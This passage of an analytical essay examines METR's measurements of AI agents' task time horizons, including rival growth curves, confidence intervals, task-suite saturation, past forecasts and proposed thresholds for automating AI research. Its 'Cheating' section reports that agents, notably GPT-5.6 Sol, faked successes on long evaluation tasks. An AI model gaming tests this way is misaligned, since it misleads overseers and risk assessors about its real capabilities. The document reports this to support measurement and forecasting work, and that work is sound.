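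Their curve also implies a ceiling that models have already passed. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025. The frontier on TH1 was then between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138, so the ceiling would be between about three and four and a half hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to be above that range in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, and later models have gone far beyond it.

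A second model in the same paper, which is harder to dismiss, treats a system's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A straight line on METR's graph is therefore compatible with a series of separate advances, each of which eventually levels off. Their fit put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, but the general argument doesn't depend on that date.

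The most careful treatment of rival curves comes from Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Instead of calculating horizons and then fitting a line to them, Moss estimated the difficulty of the tasks, the ability of the models and the growth of ability over time together, from the TH1.1 results. Ability could follow one of four shapes:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
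- a quadratic curve, which means doublings that keep getting faster
- a power law, which can bend either way
- an S-curve with a ceiling

All four fitted about equally well, with scores for predicting held-out results within about six points of each other and predicted probabilities that were almost equally accurate. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's 131 days.

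The forecasts were much further apart. On average, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reached it. For a horizon of 125 years, an extreme threshold that some forecasters use, the straight line and the quadratic were more than two and a half years apart. Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it.

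### Why similar pasts give different futures

A made-up example shows how this happens. Let t be time in years, measured from the middle of a two-year stretch of data, and let two curves have these equations:

A: log₂(h) = c + 3t

B: log₂(h) = c + 3t + 0.5(t² − 0.5)

On curve A, the horizon doubles every four months throughout, while on curve B the doubling speeds up. During the two years of data, from t = −1 to t = 1, the curves are never more than a quarter of a doubling apart, or about 19%. METR's error bars on a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so measurements of a handful of models could not distinguish A from B. But the gap depends on t², which grows quickly outside the window. Two years after the data end, at t = 3, the curves are 4.25 doublings apart, and B's horizon is 19 times as long as A's. If A's horizon is five hours when the data end,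 A takes another 20 months to reach a horizon of one work-month, and B takes 13.

A longer history should make curvature easier to see. A METR researcher made this point in the discussion under Moss's post, noting that the data go back to 2019. The researcher guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it well. Moss then added the older TH1 results, and the curves' scores ended up even closer together, within about three points. The older models add a visible kink to the data that none of the smooth curves fits well. Moss would rather leave those models out, and mentions a line with a break around the time of o1 as a natural alternative, but didn't fit one.

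So the data give much stronger support for continued growth up to the latest measurements than for any particular growth curve. One useful result from Moss's power law is that the data didn't favour growth slower than exponential.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on how the horizon is defined. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a supporter of horizons measured against people's own success rates argues that those horizons grow hyperbolically, while METR's fixed 50% horizon probably grows exponentially. Both can be true, because a measure that becomes infinite when a model matches people at every task length must rise ever more steeply as the model nears that point.

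### What the confidence intervals leave out

The intervals in the table come from the same bootstrap as the intervals for single horizons, except that METR also refits the line to each sample. An easy or hard sample of tasks tends to shift all the models' horizons in the same direction, so it has little effect on the slope. As a result, the paper's interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, extends only about 19% either side of the estimate.

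This bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for a change in the kind of task METR chooses. The TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days is just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR explains, that interval describes the range of results that an entirely new set of tasks might give, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, though it revised some of them. With so much overlap, chance alone should have changed the result less.

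The list of models also stays fixed. TH1.1 had only 11 frontier models in January 2026, and a model counts as frontier only if METR has measured it. METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models in a separate sensitivity analysis, but the published interval for the doubling time doesn't include that variation.

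The intervals also leave out errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that random errors hardly affect the doubling time. Errors that grow with task length could affect it more, especially over a short window.

The interval of 107 to 161 days assumes exponential growth, and its largest omission is the possibility that doublings are getting faster or slower. METR's January note gives an example from the AI Futures Model, where the parameter that controls whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last can alone move the arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

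## How models released since March 2025 compare with the trend

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the best model it had measured was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month earlier, with a horizon of about one hour. At the trend's rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach two hours in September 2025, four hours in April 2026 and eight hours in November 2026. The best models since then have had horizons well above the trend.

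The table compares the measured horizons with two projections starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One uses the seven-month doubling time, and the other uses the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models but trusted less. The measurements for the first three models come from the January 2026 release of TH1.1, in which METR recalculated its older results. The next six come from METR's corrected data, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and Faisal reported the figure for GPT-6 Astra. All lengths are in hours.

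| Model | Released | Projected at 7 months | Projected at 143 days | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | start | start | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
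| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (on TH2) | 2026 | 6–8 | 14–22 | about a work week | not reported |

The lower projections for GPT-6 Astra are for the start of September 2026, and the higher ones are for November 20, the day METR published the result.

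Most of the measured horizons are about twice as long as the seven-month projection. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about four times as long as projected, and those of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra exceed the projection by even more. Under the seven-month projection, horizons would not reach 12 hours until March 2027, more than a year after Opus 4.6 came out, or 40 hours, roughly a work week, until the spring of 2028.

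The choice of starting model doesn't explain this. Kwa and colleagues' trend line, which reached a work-month in mid-2029, gives a horizon of around 50 minutes for February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was slightly longer, so starting from it makes the old trend look a little better than it was.

The 143-day projection fits much better than the seven-month projection, which falls inside only GPT-5.4's interval. The 143-day projection falls inside the interval of every model up to GPT-5.4, though only just for Opus 4.6, and is too low for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are not fully independent, because METR ran all the models on TH1.1 on the same tasks. If those tasks favour recent models, all the comparisons are affected.

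### Why the change was hard to see in 2025

On the original suite, the same models' results showed no clear change in the trend. METR's January 2026 release lists TH1 horizons for nine models that came out between April and November 2025, from o3 to Opus 4.5. A projection that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes on that suite and doubles every seven months falls within the intervals of all nine. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281, and the projection was 95 minutes.

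All nine estimates were at or above the projection, which might have been an early sign of faster growth. But the intervals were so wide that the old trend remained plausible, and METR wrote in January 2026 that the growth it had measured over 2025 was consistent with the historical rate. The same release raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes and made the faster growth much easier to see.

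Growth since March 2025 has also been uneven across developers. Anthropic's best measured horizon more than doubled in the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a measured horizon of 5.9 hours, and GPT-5.4, released three months later, had one of 5.7 hours, a difference far too small to be meaningful given the confidence intervals.

Some of the unevenness probably comes from noise. METR's definition of the frontier amplifies it, because a model is more likely to join the trend line if its horizon is overestimated by chance. This may have happened with Opus 4.6. Its horizon fell to between seven and nine hours in several of Barry's variations, and the best Google and OpenAI models of the same two months had horizons of about six hours. If the true frontier in early 2026 was seven or eight hours, it was still more than twice the seven-month projection.

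### When the suite ran out of hard tasks

METR added Opus 4.6 to its graph on February 20, 2026. It first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six hours to nearly 98, as Aigazine reported. Eleven days later, METR corrected a calculation that had made its success curves too shallow, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

The correction lowered the estimate by about a sixth and the top of the interval by more than a third, to 61 hours in METR's later data. The top of the interval comes from samples of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. In those samples, the curve reaches 50% at a task length beyond that of almost every task in the suite, and a slight change in the curve's slope can move that point by tens of hours.

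The underlying problem is saturation. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

The shortage of tasks was worse at greater lengths. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, so succeeding at one more or one fewer changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it announced the horizon as "at least 16 hours", although its data file gives 17.4 hours. On the same day, METR warned on the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

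Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty interval. TH1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1, and this alone lowered the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the suite never had many long tasks. METR acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original graph mostly took its contractors eight hours or less.

By October 6, five months after Mythos Preview, METR had added no further models to the graph, so forecasters had almost no METR data on whether growth had slowed over the summer.

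Public models also lag behind the models AI companies use internally. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as summarised by Metavert, covered February and March. It estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours and that internal models were probably already at 16 hours or more. A developer would automate its research with its internal models first, so a date forecast from public models is likely to be somewhat late.

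### Cheating

Cheating makes the longest tasks even harder to use for estimating time horizons. In the period the Frontier Risk Report covers, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR can rescore the cheating it finds, but any cheating it misses inflates the horizon estimate, and each missed case has a larger effect because there are few results at that length.

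OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not give it a reliable horizon at all. METR's report of June 26, 2026 gave three figures, which Metavert lists:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR said that it considered none of these a robust measurement.

The same runs can give very different horizons depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating runs are left out (three successes in seven runs), and 60% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first two rules and above 16 hours under the third. How far above depends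 on a fitted curve that very few longer tasks constrain, which is how a suite with no task over 30 hours can produce a horizon of 270 hours.

Estimates of frontier progress in the first half of 2026 depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is scored. If cheating counts as failure, the model was no better than Opus 4.6 had been more than four months earlier. If the cheating runs are excluded, the time horizon grew about sixfold over that period. If cheating counts as success, the model's horizon passed 167 hours, or one work-month, in June 2026, which is the usual threshold for automating AI research. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest.

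Counting cheating as failure seems the best choice for this forecast, because a developer gains nothing from a faked research result. But it probably underestimates the model's ability, since an agent may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly, and nobody can tell from the run alone. The 11.3 hours is then closer to a lower limit than to a best guess. It is still more than twice the seven-month projection of about five hours for that date.

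### What METR changed in November

Kinniment and colleagues released the new suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026, in an update whose title includes the claim that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, TH2 includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier suites, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

On TH2, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the frontier horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal takes both figures from a report in The Information and gives no exact horizon or interval for any model.

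The two figures agree with each other and with the older data. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings. Each doubling took 3.4 months if reaching 40 hours took until the start of September 2026, or 3.9 months if it took until the day of the update. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the interval of 104 to 158 days for METR's last fit to TH1.1, where the doubling time for models since 2023 was 129 days. The results from the new suite therefore mainly show that the growth of 2025 and early 2026 continued over a range that TH1.1 could not measure, rather than suddenly accelerating.

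A drawback of the longer tasks is that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates of how long a task would take. This was already true of the longest tasks in TH1.1, but in TH2 it is true of the task set as a whole.

The seven-month trend projected a time horizon of just under eight hours for November 20, so for the trend to hold, the task-length estimates behind GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon would have to be about five times too long on average. Individual estimates can be that far off. Barry found that about a fifth of METR's earlier estimates were wrong by more than a factor of four, in one direction or the other. But for the average to be five times too long, nearly all the errors would have to be overestimates. Some bias in that direction is likely, because overestimated tasks tend to collect at the long end of the scale, but a fivefold bias is hard to believe.

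A smaller bias would still affect the growth rate. If METR's estimates for the week-long tasks are twice the true times, but the times for one-hour tasks are right, then the frontier went from one hour to 20. That is 4.3 doublings, which puts the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 4.2 and 4.8 months. This is noticeably longer than 3.6 months but still much shorter than seven. The horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, and the estimate isn't precise enough to justify the decimal in "3.6".

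Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks, an appendix of diagnostics for the horizons, and a new modelling method they call MCI. Some of this addresses a need raised in October by two outsiders, Nguyen and Fithian, who recommended reading horizons together with diagnostic plots of how closely task difficulty follows human time. They said this would matter more as suites grew to include longer tasks. An agent's predicted success on a week-long task means little if week-long tasks are no harder for it than day-long ones.

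In March, Cotra had raised a different doubt about tasks of this length, suspecting that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A typical one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, is almost impossible to split among several people. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little more easily, but its parts keep affecting each other. Month-long software projects divide quite well, and people often finish them faster by working on separate parts at once.

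This matters for TH2 because METR's definition of a task excludes work that people could simply split up. If a 160-hour task consists of eight 20-hour tasks with clean boundaries, an agent that completes it has shown good organisation and a low error rate, but it may not have shown that it can handle a 160-hour problem that can't be divided. A colleague of Cotra's proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need. Many very long tasks would be shorter by that measure, and so would the horizons of the newest models. However, timing a whole team is even more expensive than timing one person.

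### How earlier forecasts did

The most aggressive forecasts of 2025 predicted faster progress than has occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, included a curve in which each doubling took less time than the last. A commenter in the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read that curve as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would get there, since GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. The commenter was right, as GPT-5.2, released that December, had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes, and the early Mythos Preview was still at 3.1 hours in April 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best model was at 75%.

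ryan_greenblatt had also taken very fast progress seriously, and in August 2025 looked back at what it would have meant. It might have brought a 50% horizon of eight hours by that month, through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures on tasks. GPT-5's horizon was then a little over two hours on TH1. Opus 4.6 was the first model with an estimate above eight hours, six months later.

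In an informal poll around the end of 2025, METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the frontier horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 (12 respondents) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents). Together, these answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours. One reader objected that this was far above the trend, because the longest horizon METR had published by then was two hours and 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about ten hours.

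If "about a work week" means roughly 40 hours, both events happened. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. The staff's forecasts score 0.10 on the first question and 0.50 on the second, for an average of 0.30. Answering 50% to both would have scored 0.25. Two closely related questions are little evidence of anyone's forecasting skill, but the staff underestimated progress even though they knew the data better than almost anybody.

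The respondents better anticipated the difficulty of measurement. They put the chance that METR would have a comparable number to report at only about 60%, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

Cotra's forecast of January 14, 2026 did somewhat better. Its median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. A work week is right at the 80th percentile, so the forecast was mildly low, but a well-calibrated forecaster should miss by this much fairly often.

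By March 5, Cotra had raised the guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, partly because of Opus 4.6 and partly because agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to new code. Each of these projects would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra considered them unusually well specified, and thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on work of that kind.

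The November result suggests that this revision went too far. At 3.6 months per doubling, even going from 40 hours to 80 would take longer than the weeks left in the year. A newer model could still get there, and the comparison depends on how METR treats cheating, since GPT-5.6 Sol was at 71 hours in June with the cheating runs excluded. But as of early December, the January forecast is closer than the March one. Cotra had also expected METR to have trouble building software tasks that could measure the frontier through the end of the year. METR managed it, but had to estimate how long most of the tasks take humans.

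*METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response to the January release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That period isn't over, but METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is also tenfold a year and shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

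## Which horizon would amount to automating AI research

Forecasters have to choose the point on METR's graph at which AI research becomes automated. The choice depends on which tasks AI research consists of, how long those tasks take people, and how much of the work people can still do if the research is to count as automated. Agents' scores don't settle these questions, so two forecasters can agree on every measurement and on the doubling time and still choose threshold horizons that differ a thousandfold.

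METR's January note describes data that would let forecasters convert an agent's horizon into a speed-up of research. Someone would have to record how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, on tasks of known length and with agents of known horizon. This would take detailed records, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools. Forecasters chose the thresholds now in use by judgment, without such records.

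### From forty hours to a month

One of the lowest values, 40 hours, comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Four of them brought up task length as a way to track progress towards automated research, from agents that could handle software tasks of one or two hours to agents that complete research projects of 40 hours or more on their own.

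Those four offered 40 hours as a milestone, and the paper reports no argument that this is long enough for research. There is now also a little evidence from practice. GPT-6 Astra has reached about 40 hours on METR's tasks, and AI is probably the main reason Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That is a large effect, but it is far from full automation of research.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached "tens of hours", and that this would shorten the remaining wait for a one-month horizon. They chose one month as a marker of AI's economic effects and dangers, and couldn't rule out that a system with that horizon would transform society even at 50% reliability. They did not argue that a one-month horizon would complete the automation of AI research, although forecasters often use it that way.

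ryan_greenblatt also gave the month a modest role, writing in August 2025 that AI research "might start speeding up substantially" at that horizon. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treats such a speed-up as one of several plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

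### METR's level of concern

METR assesses the risks of individual models, so it has had to consider what horizon would be dangerous. It counts AI research as automated only if AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion.

METR had concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to reach this level. "Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That definition is weak because it assumes the size of the improvement, which METR would need to predict to assess future risk. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI could reach in the next six months.

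METR drew many bootstrap samples from its data. For each sample, it estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then projected the horizon forward. It started each projection 60 days early because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes. Most alternative calculations gave an upper bound below 20 hours. METR considered 20 hours a justified ceiling after seeing confidential information from OpenAI.

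METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon was below the level needed for catastrophic risk, but it never named that level.

There are several reasons for that judgment. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails. It would probably also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. For a tenfold speed-up, a person can spend at most six minutes on work that used to take an hour. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code takes longer than that, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require nearly complete automation of engineering, with very little oversight. METR had also found that agents were less useful in practice than their benchmark results suggested.

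The six-month projection held for OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.4's horizon was still below six hours in March 2026. Anthropic's early Claude Mythos Preview passed the 13-hour figure in April, but the projection didn't cover Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Astra's horizon has since risen well above 20 hours, so the old reassurance no longer applies. The report doesn't establish how close a 40-hour horizon is to the level that would worry METR.

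### Thresholds of years

The longest thresholds come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each chose an 80% horizon as the threshold for this milestone.

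The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Lifland's median is 125 years. At 167 working hours a month, one year is about 2,000 hours and 125 years is about 250,000.

In the discussion of that update, recorded on the AI Futures Project page, Lifland attributed most of the disagreement to Kokotajlo's views that an Automated Coder can be less reliable and that the tasks it must automate are shorter. The disagreement about length partly concerns how to count work that many people do in parallel. Suppose 50 engineers spend two and a half years building a system. A forecaster could count this as one task of 125 years, 50 tasks of two and a half years, or thousands of tasks of a few days each. Nobody works for 125 years, so a threshold that long makes sense only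 if at least some teamwork counts as a single task.

Kokotajlo also argues that agents only need a horizon long enough to begin improving quickly, so that it stays longer than the tasks they have to do next. They don't need to handle every long task at the start. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument. The argument makes the threshold depend on how fast AI improves itself, which is one of the things the forecast is meant to estimate.

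The definition of the milestone is also hard to apply. The group later reworded it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company faces this choice, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether AI had passed the milestone. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

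In this model, even an AI with a 125-year horizon would automate only the coding. The group treats research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, as a separate skill. AI doesn't match the best human researchers at it until a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Horizon | Success rate | Who gives it | What it is supposed to mark |
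|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of hours | 50% | Kwa and colleagues | Substantial automation of AI research |
| 40 hours or more | Not given | Four researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues | Agents that complete research projects alone |
| Above 20 hours, exact level not named | 50% | METR | Possible catastrophic risk, including from researchers working over ten times as fast |
| One month | 50% | Kwa and colleagues | Large economic value and potentially catastrophic actions |
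| One month | Not given | ryan_greenblatt | A possible start to a substantial speed-up |
| One year | 80% | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Replacement of a company's coding staff |
| 125 years | 80% | Lifland, AI Futures Project | Replacement of a company's coding staff |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. An estimate that substantial automation requires a horizon of tens of hours is compatible with an estimate that replacing every engineer requires a horizon of a year. But Kokotajlo and Lifland have the same milestone in mind and still differ by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. Disagreement over whether long projects can be split cleanly into short ones explains a good part of the remaining spread.

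### The case for a low threshold

Cotra suspects that projects of many months are really collections of shorter tasks. If this is true in an extreme form, she writes in Planned Obsolescence, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. A manager agent would spend its 80 hours dividing up the current goal, and other agents would each complete one part. If they all kept good enough records, no single agent would need to understand the whole project.

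Agents are well suited to this way of working because they are faster than people and many copies can run at once. They are also cheaper: Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would cost for the same task, assuming pay of about $144 an hour. A team of agents could therefore do far more planning, documentation and task tracking than human teams do.

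Human organisations lend the idea some support, since they finish projects that outlast many of the people who work on them. On this view, the threshold is the length of the longest part of AI research that can't usefully be divided, which might be only a week or two.

### The case for a high threshold

Cotra doubts that the arrangement would fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture, which task lists don't fully capture. It might take two months to divide a six-month project so cleanly that a team without this sense could complete it. That is about 330 hours, four times what an 80-hour agent can handle. Agents could try to divide the planning too, but planning probably suffers most when nobody sees the whole project.

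Combining the parts also takes work. If one agent's training code assumes a different data format from another's, both parts can pass their own tests and still fail when combined. In research, an early result can also show that the later parts should not have been planned.

A longer horizon on METR's original tasks also wouldn't show that an agent can choose a research problem, because the instructions specify the goal. Cotra thinks full automation would take a surprising amount of progress in research judgment and creativity. There are some signs of such progress. A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

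METR's original tasks don't test teamwork either, but AI researchers have to coordinate with managers and colleagues. Agents that joined a human research group would have to work with its members. If agents replaced the whole group, they would still have to coordinate with each other, though perhaps less than people do.

### One month of research in parts

The horizon needed to automate a research project depends heavily on how the work divides into parts, as a made-up example shows. A researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data improves small language models. The project takes 167 hours of the researcher's time, not counting hours while experiments run unattended. The last column of the table shows whether each part resembles METR's original tasks, which have a stated goal and a result that a program can score.

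| Part | Human hours | Resembles METR's original tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Read earlier work and choose the question | 20 | No |
| Design the experiments and choose what to measure | 12 | No |
| Write the filtering and training code | 30 | Yes |
| Reproduce a known result and fix bugs | 20 | Yes |
| Set up and run the main experiments | 25 | Yes |
| Interpret the results and choose follow-ups | 20 | No |
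| Set up and run the follow-ups | 20 | Yes |
| Write the paper | 15 | No |
| Discuss the work with colleagues | 5 | No |

By length alone, a one-week horizon covers the entire project, since no part takes more than 30 hours. But METR's measurements are good evidence only for the four parts that resemble its tasks, which take 95 hours, or 57% of the total. The other 72 hours are work for which a software horizon is weak evidence. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and no task had more than eight. They thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The second part of the project is similar to designing AI evaluations, which recent models did badly for METR.

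If agents did the 95 hours of work perfectly and the researcher did the rest, the researcher could complete about 2.3 times as many projects. If checking the agents' work took a tenth of the time they saved, the figure would be just over two. To reach METR's tenfold speed-up, the researcher could spend no more than 17 hours on the whole project, so agents would also have to take over most of the reading, designing, interpreting and writing. Extending the horizon on coding tasks from a week to a year would not achieve that unless agents also improved at those tasks.

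A one-week horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent can complete the 95 hours of work either. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as the worked example of METR's curve (b = 0.76) has a predicted 58% chance of success on the 30-hour part, 63% on the 25-hour part and 68% on each of the 20-hour parts. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing all four at the first attempt is 17%. On METR's curve, the same agent would have a 28% chance of completing a single 95-hour task, so splitting the work helps only if someone catches the failures and has the agent try again. Three independent attempts at each part would raise the chance of completing all four to 82%. In practice they would help less, because an agent's repeated runs at the same task usually have the same result.

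The hours in the table are those of a researcher who has worked on the project from the beginning. A new agent that takes over one part is more like the contractors who needed at least five times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If an outsider needed five times as long here, the 30-hour part would become a 150-hour task, and every part except the discussions would be beyond a one-week horizon. The real penalty is probably smaller, because the maintainers needed only five to 20 minutes for each problem, so the contractors spent most of their time learning the code. That learning would be a smaller share of a part that takes days, and good notes would reduce the penalty further. Still, the penalty gives some support to the argument for a one-month horizon based on how long new employees take to learn a job.

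### What a horizon of years would mean

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note, warns that "speculating about the effects of a months- or years-long time horizon is fraught." One reason is that METR never precisely defined the population of tasks its suite samples. This is a limited problem for tasks that take minutes or hours. For tasks that take months, different reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends and give the same agent very different horizons.

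Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are fairly difficult but easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects the 90% horizon on such tasks to be more like hours or days. If that is right, agents are passing Kokotajlo's one-year mark on some software tasks, though at a lower success rate, while their horizon on METR's broader suite is about a week. A one-year threshold therefore means little unless the forecaster says which tasks it covers.

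An agent with a long enough horizon might also be able, in practice, to complete tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people don't normally judge intelligence by the longest task someone can do. Teenagers, for example, write fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play. If an agent acquires whatever lets people keep going, such as noticing mistakes and remembering what matters, length might stop being an obstacle.

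Kwa and colleagues note that if an AGI can do every task human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon is infinite, because no task length brings its success rate below 50%. The horizon would therefore have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system arrived. An infinite horizon wouldn't make the system all-powerful, and this argument doesn't show that horizons of a year or a century are close to infinite. People's success also falls on longer tasks, as it did for METR's contractors.

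The choice of threshold matters less if the horizon is heading for infinity, because it would then pass one year and 125 years in quick succession. With a constant doubling time, Lifland's 125-year threshold takes seven more doublings than Kokotajlo's one-year threshold. In the AI Futures Model, where doublings get faster under the forecasters' central settings, switching from one threshold to the other moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by only 14 months. But the model is then very sensitive to how quickly the doublings speed up. Kwa objected to this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a model with eight parameters instead of 33.

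By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in such thresholds. It wrote that the horizon needed for an Automated Coder was unclear, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. Its forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no benefit. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift corresponding to an Automated Coder is 20, while the full model gives 32. They are only 0.7 doublings apart, compared with seven doublings for the two horizon thresholds.

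Uplift gives the forecast a clearer end point but a much less certain starting point. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at two. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate the benefit, put it at four in an April 2026 survey. Starting points of 1.2 and four are nearly four doublings apart, measured in uplift minus one.

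## How much the required success rate changes the horizon

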